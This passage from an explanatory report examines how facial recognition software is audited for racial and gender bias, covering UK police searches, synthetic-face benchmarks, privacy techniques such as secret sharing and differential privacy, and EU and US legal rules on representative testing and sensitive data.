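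According to the council's own documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The evidence for that loss of effectiveness is weak, because a possible match may not be correct. Here are two invented ways 1,000 searches could produce the same fall in possible matches.

| | Right person returned | Only wrong people returned | Total with a possible match |
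|---|---|---|---|
| Few suspects on file, lower threshold | 145 | 415 | 560 |
| Few suspects on file, higher threshold | 138 | 2 | 140 |
| Many suspects on file, lower threshold | 450 | 110 | 560 |
| Many suspects on file, higher threshold | 136 | 4 | 140 |

In the first case, the higher threshold removes seven good leads and 413 bad ones, so returning to the lower threshold would be indefensible. In the second, it removes 314 good leads, some of which might have solved serious crimes. With the laboratory's clear photographs, a stricter threshold removed most false matches and hardly any correct ones. Stills from shop cameras are less clear, so the police probably lost between seven and 314 good leads. They could have estimated the number by following up a random sample of the searches that lost their matches and checking how many of those matches were correct.

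Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, but that nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Home Office said trained officers review all results and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted the bias.

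The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the problem for more than a year. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### What the inspectors found

After the bias became public, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to examine searches of stored photographs. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Police had run 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That is about 216,000 searches, counted whether or not they found the right person.

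UK police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, to be checked before anyone acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The laboratory's tests therefore describe a more careful search than some officers run, and officers do not always make the checks that the Home Office offers as the safeguard against bias.

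CaraComp also lists patchy logging among the inspectors' findings, while Bot Mutiny attributes that complaint to Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch. The data regulator had already called for clearer records in its own audits of police forces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Poor logging is harder to excuse for searches of stored photographs than for face recognition in the street. A named officer deliberately runs each search for a particular case, so the force could record the suspect's apparent ethnicity, the results and what later enquiries showed without collecting anything about bystanders. Following up 3,000 searches, about 1% of the year's total, would give a first estimate of how often matches mislead investigators and whether this happens more for some groups. It would miss some errors, because some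 suspects are never identified.

The inspectors also found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police must delete such images, but the Home Office has said that its database cannot delete them in bulk, Computer Weekly reports. In 2022 a police lead on records warned chief constables that police might be unlawfully keeping an estimated 19 million images.

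Keeping photographs that should have been deleted violates the privacy of the people pictured and exposes them to false matches. If police arrested members of one group too readily, that group has more such photographs on file. Deleting the photographs would protect these people and reduce false matches without removing anything an auditor has a right to use.

### Recording the ethnicity of a crowd

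Records of live camera use don't show the ethnic mix of the people who walk past. Police could find it by asking people, or by having a person or software judge it from appearance. British law treats data that reveal ethnic origin as sensitive, and storing them only briefly does not remove the privacy concern. Western Australia's information commissioner notes that holding personal information for a very short time still counts as collecting it (OIC WA, 2026).

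Asking people is the least intrusive method. An interviewer standing beyond the cameras could ask a random sample of passers-by how they describe their ethnicity, without taking a name or a photograph. Anyone could refuse, but refusals could bias the results. If 20% of the crowd were Black but Black people were half as likely as others to answer, their estimated share would be 11%, and their false alert rate would look almost twice as high as it was. An interviewer who did not work for the police would probably get more answers.

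An officer or another observer could tally people's apparent ethnicity without their cooperation, either on the spot or from a sample of the CCTV footage, which South Wales Police kept for 31 days anyway. The people pictured would have no say, and observers would misjudge some of them, particularly people of mixed ethnicity. But Edgell had already sorted the people who set off alerts by how they looked. Dividing a count based on appearance by one based on self-description can give a wrong rate even when both counts are accurate, so a tally by eye may fit existing police records better.

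Software could classify every face by race, add it to a running total and delete the image. This would count everyone without keeping data on individuals, but classification mistakes would distort the result. In a crowd that was 10% Black, a classifier that recognised 95% of Black people correctly but labelled 5% of everyone else as Black would label 14% of the crowd as Black, making the false alert rate for Black people look almost 30% lower than it was. Blur or bad light could also cause errors in both the classification and the match for the same face. Worse, a police force would be sorting millions of people by race without asking them, using equipment that could later count or follow a particular minority, much as CloudWalk's software did with Uyghurs.

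That intrusion would add very little precision. Suppose the Metropolitan Police knew for certain that a quarter of the people it scanned were Black. Eight false alerts out of ten would then imply a false alert rate 12 times as high for Black people as for everyone else, but with so few alerts the true ratio could be from about 2 to more than 100. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would measure the crowd's make-up to within three percentage points if everyone answered, and classifying the other three million would barely narrow the range for the ratio. A force that wants a better estimate should survey a few typical deployments and add up false alerts over several years.

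## Audits with synthetic or fewer identifiable faces

The audits described so far all used pictures of real people. Researchers have also tried testing software on artificial faces, estimating errors without knowing who is in the pictures, and adding up results without seeing anyone's ethnicity. Such a method eases the conflict between representation and privacy only if it measures errors in the affected population. It also matters whose privacy the method protects and from whom, since hiding people's ethnicity from an auditor doesn't hide their faces from the police.

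### Changing one feature of a face

Sony AI used an image generator to paint over bystanders in FHIBE, but a generator can also produce a whole person who does not exist. In one common type, a list of numbers determines the face, and a small change to the numbers changes the face slightly. To control skin tone, researchers generate thousands of faces, ask people to rate the skin tone of each, and find the direction in which the numbers must move for the ratings to rise. If *z* is the list for one face and *G* is the generator, the altered face is

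*G*(*z* + *c* × *v*)

where *v* is the direction for skin tone and *c* is how far to move. Moving along *v* might also lengthen the hair, if the two features tended to go together in the photographs the generator learned from. The researchers therefore adjust *v* until it is at right angles to the directions for hair length, age and the other features they have rated.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used this method to re-examine the main finding of *Gender Shades*. They trained two programs to guess gender. On parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the companies' software had. The researchers then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. On these faces, skin tone had a negligible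 effect, while hair length, age and facial hair all mattered. Both programs made more errors on women with short hair. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, so errors related to hair length could have been mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

All four researchers had Amazon affiliations, and *Actionable Auditing* had criticised Amazon's software the year before. They did not test any commercial products, so their result cannot show why the companies' software failed.

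Even if hair were the whole explanation, darker-skinned women could still be worse off. Suppose a program gets the gender wrong for 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 60% of the darker-skinned women in a population have short hair and 10% of the lighter-skinned women do, the error rate is 14% for darker-skinned women and 6.5% for lighter-skinned women. A test on synthetic faces with matched hair would find no gap. That result would help an engineer decide what to fix, but an auditor who wants to know whom the program harms needs the error rates for the population as it is.

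The generator also made unintended changes. It often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, and it tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Earrings may have made those women easier to classify, which would hide some of the errors.

### Invented people in recognition tests

Recognition is harder to test with synthetic faces because no real person exists to settle whether two pictures match. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, relied on human judgement. They made six versions of each of 100 random faces, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 invented people to produce 10,200 images, and formed 48,000 pairs. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person. The researchers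 dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five.

All three research models in the study had the lowest error rates on White faces. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. The researchers altered every group's faces in the same way, so differences in pose or lighting between groups are unlikely to explain these gaps.

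The answers counted as correct are still only the annotators' opinions. People tend to recognise faces from their own group better, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. They found no sign of such a bias in the answers, but they had no real identities to check them against. The test is also smaller than its 48,000 pairs suggest, because it has only 100 invented people per group. By the rule of three, a model that made no mistakes on the test could still have a true error rate of up to 3%.

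Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks*, introduced a larger benchmark called DIF-V. They gave text descriptions to four image generators to make 30 pictures of each of 926 invented people from eight racial groups. The table shows, for six of the groups, how often two recognition models correctly determined whether two pictures showed the same person.

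| Group | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 77.7% | 63.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Black | 86.4% | 79.0% |
| White | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Indian | 92.9% | 89.6% |

These figures do not estimate the error rate in any population, because Baltsou and colleagues chose hard pairs. For each invented person, they used the two least similar pictures, and they paired different people who looked as alike as possible.

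One result shows how fragile such a test can be. At a threshold meant to accept 1% of pairs of strangers, ArcFace accepted 84.4% of the matching Indian pairs but only 2.2% of the matching East Asian pairs. The published percentages are consistent with two acceptances out of 91 matching East Asian pairs and about as many pairs of strangers. One per cent of 91 is less than one pair, so the most similar pair of strangers probably set the threshold. If the generator had produced two East Asian people with nearly the same face, that one pair could have distorted the result for the whole group.

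The comparison between ArcFace and FaceNet is also doubtful. Baltsou and colleagues made the variations of each person with tools that use ArcFace to keep the face recognisable. ArcFace was more accurate than FaceNet for every racial group, perhaps partly because the tools had used ArcFace's own measure of whether two faces match.

DIF-V includes a non-binary group, which most benchmarks lack. The researchers tried 20 words or phrases before settling on four, including "androgynous person". But non-binary people don't necessarily look androgynous, so the results may not apply to most of them.

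### Comparing bias on synthetic and real faces

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) tested 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real benchmarks. The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models in much the same order as the real benchmarks did. Their average rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. Two datasets designed for testing did far worse. SynMulti-PIE scored 0.03, and ControlFace10k scored −0.52, which means it tended to rank the better models lower.

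Agreement was generally weakest at thresholds strict enough to allow no false matches. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to synthetic faces of different people looking unnaturally alike. Such weak agreement is a serious problem for an audit of wrongful matches. Ranking models correctly also does not guarantee accurate error rates for groups of people.

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested eight face recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic examiners use, on images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. The images were passport photographs, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. On the CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had almost no false matches.

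Geradts then tested six of the systems on two sets of real photographs, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The table shows each group's false match rate relative to the average.

| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the lowest rate in both real sets, as in the synthetic test, and Indian faces were above average. Black faces were above average in one real set and below it in the other. An auditor could therefore trust the synthetic faces to show that White people had an advantage, but not to rank the other groups.

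The size of the bias depended on the image generator. For court, forensic experts convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. When Geradts used one conversion for everyone, it overstated the evidence against some groups relative to others. The gap between the groups at the extremes was a factor of five to nine with one generator and two to three with another that worked from the same descriptions.

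Generators produce faces with too little variety for some groups. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates from one generator, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones, because they looked too much like someone already in the set. Similar faces produce more false matches, so this lack of variety can make software look more biased than it is.

Discarding lookalikes can also hide bias. Geradts found almost no difference between groups on synthetic passport photographs, while NIST finds large gaps in false matches even with excellent pictures. Geradts's study had used ArcFace to remove anyone whose passport picture was too similar to another person's, and such pairs are the most likely to cause false matches. The similar results across groups may therefore come from this selection rather than from fair software.

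Synthetic faces are safer for testing whether a software change helps. Geradts tested a correction that compares each score with the scores the same face gets against 600 others. It halved the gap in log likelihood ratios on synthetic video. A similar correction reduced the gap by 20% to 30% on BFW. Geradts concludes that laboratories still need real photographs to validate a system for each group and type of image.

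### The real faces behind synthetic ones

A leaked synthetic test set exposes far less than a leaked set of volunteers' photographs, because its faces don't belong to real people who could be stalked or arrested. But face generators are trained on photographs of real people. The generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used was trained on pictures from Flickr, which was also the source for IBM's *Diversity in Faces*. A synthetic audit therefore avoids exposing new test subjects but still depends on photographs of real people collected earlier, often without asking them.

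SynthFaces, which Karpukhin and colleagues released in October 2026, has about 150,000 images of some 15,000 invented people, roughly balanced by age, race and gender. Its generator was trained on numerical descriptions of about 50,000 real faces, some from the internet. To check for copying, they measured the distance from each invented face to the nearest real one in the training data. The average distance was large, but that does not rule out a few close copies, and Karpukhin and colleagues do not claim to guarantee privacy.

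Geradts searched 69,719 real faces for the closest match to a synthetic portrait. The highest similarity was 0.835, below the level for two passport pictures of the same invented person. The study had treated two invented people as too alike at 0.5. If both scores use the same scale, at least one synthetic portrait resembles a real person much more closely than Geradts allowed two invented people to resemble each other.

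Groups that are rare in the training photographs again fare worse. Karpukhin and colleagues found that invented people from rare combinations of race and age tended to look too similar, and filtering them out made the dataset less balanced. Baltsou and colleagues found that a leading generator struggled to depict albinism, vitiligo, Down syndrome and dental braces. Synthetic faces are therefore least reliable for some of the people auditors find hardest to recruit.

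SynthFaces is mainly for training software, and its makers still tested the result on real photographs. A recognition model they trained on 500,000 similar images missed matches for its worst-served racial group at 1.1 times the overall rate, averaged over five benchmarks. For a model trained on Vec2Face, the ratio was 1.5. But the fairer model was right only 76% of the time, compared with 94% for the Vec2Face model. The highest possible ratio is also lower when misses are common. If a model misses half of all matches, for example, its ratio cannot exceed 2.

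### Estimating errors without names

An auditor may have plenty of real photographs but not know which ones show the same person. Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, estimate error rates from the similarity scores alone. Strangers' scores cluster low and same-person scores cluster high, so for each group the method looks for the two curves that together best explain all the scores:

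*p*(*s*) = π*p*₁(*s*) + (1 − π)*p*₀(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is how common a score *s* is, *p*₁ is the distribution of scores for pairs of the same person, *p*₀ is the distribution for pairs of strangers, and π is the share of pairs that show the same person. The false match rate is the share of stranger pairs that score above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it.

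In an invented example, a group has 10,000 pairs, and the scores fit best if 1,000 of the pairs show the same person. If 0.2% of the curve for strangers lies above the threshold, the software has falsely matched about 18 of the other 9,000 pairs. The auditor can estimate that number without knowing which pairs they are.

The method requires a group label for every picture, a reasonable idea of π, and scores that follow the assumed type of curve. It can also use a few known identities, but the main experiments used none. On RFW, the estimates were close to the true error rates for all four racial groups, and they correctly showed that a model trained without African faces did worst on those faces. The method was less accurate on MORPH, a collection of photographs of people at different ages. There it overestimated misses and underestimated false matches, and its uncertainty ranges often excluded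 the true values. It still correctly showed that the software was less accurate for women than for men.

In an audit of police software, underestimating false matches is worse than overestimating them. The method could underestimate them whenever the software gives photos of two strangers a score typical of two photos of the same person, because the method cannot distinguish such a pair from a true match. Checking borderline pairs by hand would help, but people also find those pairs difficult to judge.

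Still, the method could protect privacy where an organisation already has the photographs. The organisation could run the software itself and give an outside auditor only the scores and group labels, so neither the auditor nor the software company would see a face. The organisation would still keep the photographs, so the people pictured would gain no protection from it.

Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, developed a similar approach for auditors who have no photographs. Their program searches the web for pictures of named people and sends them to several face recognition services. For each name, it assumes that the largest set of matching faces shows the right person, and it labels each picture by what is in effect a vote among the services' results. In tests on the names of 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes,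 its labels agreed with human ones for 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures. The human labelling had taken 200 hours.

Amazon's and Verigram's services, the two most accurate of the five, had much higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. But that group started with only ten names, and the athletes showed a different pattern. Knott and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from the photographs. The program drops any name for which it cannot find one clear set of matching faces. If the services recognise one group especially badly, the program may drop more names from that group, making the gap look smaller.

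The program analyses the pictures without storing them, so the auditor has no collection to leak. But it still sends people's faces to five companies without those people's permission, and the auditor cannot control what the companies keep.

### Adding up errors without seeing anyone's group

A list of participants' ethnicities is sensitive even without photographs. Additive secret sharing lets two servers total the errors for each group without revealing to either server who belongs to it.

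Suppose an auditor tells four volunteers whether the software falsely matched them. Each volunteer's phone stores a 1 if the person is Black and was falsely matched, and a 0 otherwise. The phone sends one server a random number from 0 to 99. It sends a second server the number that brings the total to the stored 1 or 0, ignoring hundreds.

| Volunteer | Stored on the phone | First server receives | Second server receives |
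|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Chloe | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| David | 1 | 59 | 42 |
| **Total, ignoring hundreds** | **2** | **93** | **9** |

Each server publishes only its total. The two totals, 93 and 9, add up to 102, which becomes 2 when the hundred is dropped, so the software falsely matched two Black volunteers. The first server received 37 from Amina's phone, but the phone would have been just as likely to send 37 if it had stored a 0. A second round, in which every Black volunteer's phone stores a 1, gives the size of the group, which is needed to calculate the error rate. Every phone sends numbers for every group, so taking part reveals nothing about a volunteer's ethnicity.

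The protection fails if the two servers compare what they received, so independent organisations, such as a regulator and a civil liberties group, should each run one. A volunteer could also distort the total by sending false numbers, unless the system has extra checks.

Somebody still has to obtain the photographs and run the software on them, and anyone who sees a face can guess the person's ethnicity. Secret sharing therefore adds little if the auditor already has the pictures. It is more useful when an employer uses face recognition at its doors and staff do not want to tell the employer their ethnicity. Secret sharing would then allow an audit to measure errors among the people the software affects, without creating a new file that links their faces to their ethnicity.

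### Why noise hides small groups

Even a correct total can reveal something about one person. If an audit has one Indigenous participant and reports one false match for Indigenous people, anyone who knows who took part can identify the person the software got wrong.

Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the published totals. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Including or leaving out any one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A common method for counting people draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. When ε is 1, the noise changes the count by no more than three 95% of the time.

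In an invented example, the software falsely matches 10% of each group, and the audit publishes each group's exact size. A difference of three people in the count of false matches hardly matters for a large group but can hide every false match in a small one.

| People in the group | People falsely matched | Usual range after noise | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 297 to 303 | 9.9% to 10.1% |
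| 60 | 6 | 3 to 9 | 5% to 15% |
| 20 | 2 | 0 to 5 | 0% to 25% |

Sampling uncertainty also grows as groups get smaller, but more slowly than the uncertainty from the noise. At an error rate of 10%, the noise adds more uncertainty than sampling does in groups of fewer than about 22 people. At an error rate of 1%, it does so in groups of up to about 200, which would include the group of 111 Black participants in the British police test.

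Publishing more results with the same overall protection requires more noise. If an auditor publishes separate tables by ethnicity, sex and age, each table needs about three times as much noise. The published rate for the group of 60 could then be anything from 0% to 25%.

Auditors could merge small groups, but the average might hide a high error rate in one of them. They could also give exact figures to a regulator and publish only noisy ones, though the public would then have to trust the regulator. With volunteers, it is simpler to ask permission to publish the exact figures. Twenty people who agreed to have their faces tested may also agree to let the auditor publish that the software falsely matched two of them. People in a custody database had no such choice, so an auditor has a stronger reason to add noise to their results.

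## Legal duties on representative testing and face data

European Union law includes both demands in *Saving Face*. The AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems on representative data, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of the faces and ethnic labels needed for those tests. An exception permits some use of this data for bias testing, and the EU widened it in July 2026.

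### How representative the data must be

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that identify people remotely by their faces, but not software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone lock.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a company must train, validate and test a high-risk system on data that is "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system, and reflect the place and conditions of use. The company must also look for biases and gaps in the data.

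Article 10 does not specify how many faces a dataset must contain or in what proportions it must include different groups. A dataset that matches the population's proportions could satisfy it, and so could one with equal numbers from each group. Several datasets can also meet the standard together, so a company could measure each group's error rate on a balanced set of volunteers and use other pictures to test the effect of poor lighting.

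The rule in Article 10 is narrower than the demand in *Saving Face*. It covers people on whom the system is "intended to be used", which a company might read as excluding people in the reference database. It also applies only to the company's own tests before a system goes on sale, so an outside auditor who tests the system later has no duty under it.

### Why faces and ethnicity need special permission

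Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and biometric data used to identify someone. A photograph becomes biometric data when software turns the face into numbers to recognise the person. The prohibition therefore covers both the face data and any ethnic labels in a face recognition test. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, with weaker protection.

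Explicit consent lifts the prohibition. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Tests run before the withdrawal remain lawful, so a published error rate can stand, but the tester has to stop using the person's photographs and normally has to delete them.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. This does not mean using the fewest possible faces, because a test that is too small puts people's privacy at risk without producing a useful result.

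### Six conditions for using sensitive data

Under the AI Act's exception, a company may use special-category data without consent, but only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets all six conditions. The exception was in Article 10(5) until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a.

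| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for a face recognition test |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The tester has to explain why invented faces would not do |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and the key is in a separate file |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality can open the photographs |
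| No access for other parties | The tester cannot publish the photographs as a benchmark |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The tester cannot keep the faces indefinitely for future products |
| Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary | The tester's records must explain why other data were not enough |

Geradts found that invented faces are unreliable for ranking most groups, so the first condition should be fairly easy to meet when the aim is to measure error rates. The case for real faces is weaker when an engineer only wants to know whether a software change has narrowed a gap between groups. Replacing names with codes also protects people less in face data than in most files, because anyone who knows a person can recognise their face.

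The ban on access by others protects the people pictured but makes independent checking harder. Article 4a gives permission only to providers (companies that develop AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them), so a university or campaign group cannot rely on it. The exception is most useful to companies testing themselves, which have the least reason to publish a bad result. A contractor working on a company's instructions might argue that it is not another party, but the article is unclear on this. An outside auditor therefore usually needs the volunteers' explicit consent or a national law that permits the research.

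The deletion rule could also expose more people over a series of tests. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested four products on the same 400 or so volunteers. If it had deleted the pictures after testing each product and recruited new volunteers, it would have needed about 1,600. Testers who want to reuse faces would do better to ask at the start for consent to later tests.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

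Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a adds deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For the added groups, the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the same six conditions apply.

The European Union says in the amendment's preamble that deployers can cause bias too, and gives this as a reason for the change. This is true of face recognition, where the police choose the watchlist, the threshold and the position of the cameras. But the new permission does not require anyone to look for bias. British police have a stronger duty, since the court in the Bridges case ruled against a force for failing to find out whether its software was biased.

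The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. The wider exception was one of their central concerns, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they acknowledged the risks of undetected bias. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that they supported the wider exception but wanted strict limits to prevent abuse. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, they asked lawmakers to allow the exception only where it was strictly necessary and the possible harm from bias was sufficiently serious.

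Lawmakers largely accepted the first request. The proposal had let the newcomers use sensitive data where "necessary", and the final text changed this to "strictly necessary". On the second request, the final text lists the kinds of harm that count but does not say how serious they must be. A company could therefore argue that a small difference in how well a photo app recognises its users justifies collecting their ethnicity, though a regulator could object that this is not strictly necessary.

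The amendment also postponed the duty to use representative data.

| System | Date from which Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before these dates and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

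Some border systems have even longer to comply. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives parts of the EU's large shared databases until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. *Annex X* on the same site lists these databases, including the Schengen Information System, which border guards use to check for wanted people.

The permission in Article 4a, by contrast, took effect in July 2026. As of December 2026, companies may use sensitive data to look for bias, but none has to meet Article 10 yet. The EU delayed Article 10 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For people at risk of a false match, this means a police force could install a system in 2027 and use it for more than two years before Article 10 applied.

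### Disparities that US agencies cannot measure

The Illinois lawsuits concerned private companies; U.S. federal agencies face different limits. The Privacy Act of 1974 allows them to collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work, and restricts how they share it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency typically needs approval from the White House budget office to add a question to a form, and has to invite public comment.

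In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined how agencies responded to President Biden's 2021 order to check their programmes for racial and other disparities. Of the 25 agencies that published plans, 21 named a lack of demographic data as an obstacle, and 13 had at most a partial or vague plan for getting it. None of the ten large claims-handling agencies they also studied systematically collected demographic data linked to programme performance. The tax service indicated that it would need a change in the law to link its records with the census.

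Officials who lacked data on people's race sometimes guessed. The Department of Agriculture paid $25 billion to farmers hurt by a trade dispute in 2018 and 2019, and fewer than a third of them stated their race. Staff filled in most of the rest by looking at people. The department had banned this practice in 2011, but its computer system still required an entry. Asking people for less information did not stop the government from recording their race, and it made the records less reliable.

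Besides privacy law, Gupta and colleagues blame old computer systems and a lack of money and staff. They also found evidence that some organisations resisted collecting data because it might reveal bias. The legal barriers varied, since the Social Security Administration had managed to link its records with census surveys. The study did not cover face recognition, but the lack of race labels on NIST's border photographs leaves a similar gap.

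Gupta and colleagues propose an exception to the Privacy Act for bias assessment, much like the EU's. Only a separate team that has no part in decisions about individuals would see the demographic data. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) cites their study in its 2024 recommendation, *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government*.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction that had prompted the agencies' plans. Two months later, he ordered agencies to share more records with one another to find waste and fraud. Agencies therefore have more encouragement than in 2023 to combine personal data, but less to use it to measure disparities.

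### Testing a border system on 600 faces

Suppose an EU country plans to compare travellers' faces at passport control with a watchlist of 10,000 wanted people. An independent auditor wants to test the system on 100 men and 100 women from each of three ethnic groups. The system is high-risk because it identifies people. A gate that only compared travellers with their own passports would not be high-risk, so Article 10 would not apply to it.

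The auditor has to justify the number of people tested. If the system makes no errors on 100 people from a group, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that group's error rate at 3%, so the stated purpose should be to find large problems rather than to certify the system as fair. The auditor also has to explain why synthetic faces would not be enough. Article 4a does not apply to an outside auditor, but the GDPR's minimisation rule raises much the same question.

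The border authority should not recruit the volunteers, because people may not feel free to refuse officials who decide whether they can enter the country. The auditor could recruit through an agency, away from the airport. Volunteers need to know who will hold and see their photographs, why, for how long, and how to withdraw. They should describe their own ethnicity and explicitly consent to the use of this information and their photographs. Refusing or withdrawing must not affect their travel.

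To measure false matches, the auditor needs a database of other people. Searching each volunteer against the other 599 would use only people who had consented, but the test might miss a serious problem. Suppose the software would wrongly match 5% of one group against the real watchlist. If false matches are proportional to the size of the database and the mix of people is similar, it would wrongly match only about 0.3% of that group against the other volunteers. A test of 100 people from that group would then have about a three-in-four chance of finding no false matches.

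Searching the real watchlist would produce a better answer, but the people on it have not consented. The authority could run those searches itself under Article 4a, if it met the conditions, and give the auditor only the number of errors in each group. The volunteers would have to consent to the authority using their photographs, and some would probably refuse. A separate testing team, as Gupta and colleagues propose, could keep the photographs away from officers who make decisions about travellers.

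**Protecting and deleting the data.** The auditor should store photographs, names and ethnic labels separately, and log who opens each file. If someone withdraws, the auditor should delete their photographs, the numbers the software derived from them, the ethnic label and the individual scores. The auditor can keep group totals that do not identify anyone. Losing five people from a group of 100 would raise the upper limit only from 3% to about 3.2%, so there is little need to collect extra faces. If the test finds a bias and the consent form allows it, the auditor can keep the photographs until they have checked the repair, and should then delete them.

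Suppose one of the six groups makes up 2% of travellers. A proportional sample would need 5,000 people to include 100 from that group, while a balanced sample with 100 from each group would need only 600. If the audit is meant to compare groups, data minimisation favours the balanced sample, because the extra 4,400 faces would add little to the comparison. If the authority only wants to know how many travellers it will wrongly stop each day, a proportional sample of 600 may be adequate, and would include only 12 faces from the smaller group.

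The law does not specify which of these purposes a test must serve or whose proportions the sample should match, and Article 10 could allow either sample. National census figures would poorly represent the passengers at an airport full of foreign visitors, and the people on the watchlist may be a different mix again. The auditor should record the question the test is meant to answer and the relevant population before recruiting anyone, so that a regulator can judge whether 600 faces are too many or too few. The EU's delayed technical standards may eventually narrow the choice.
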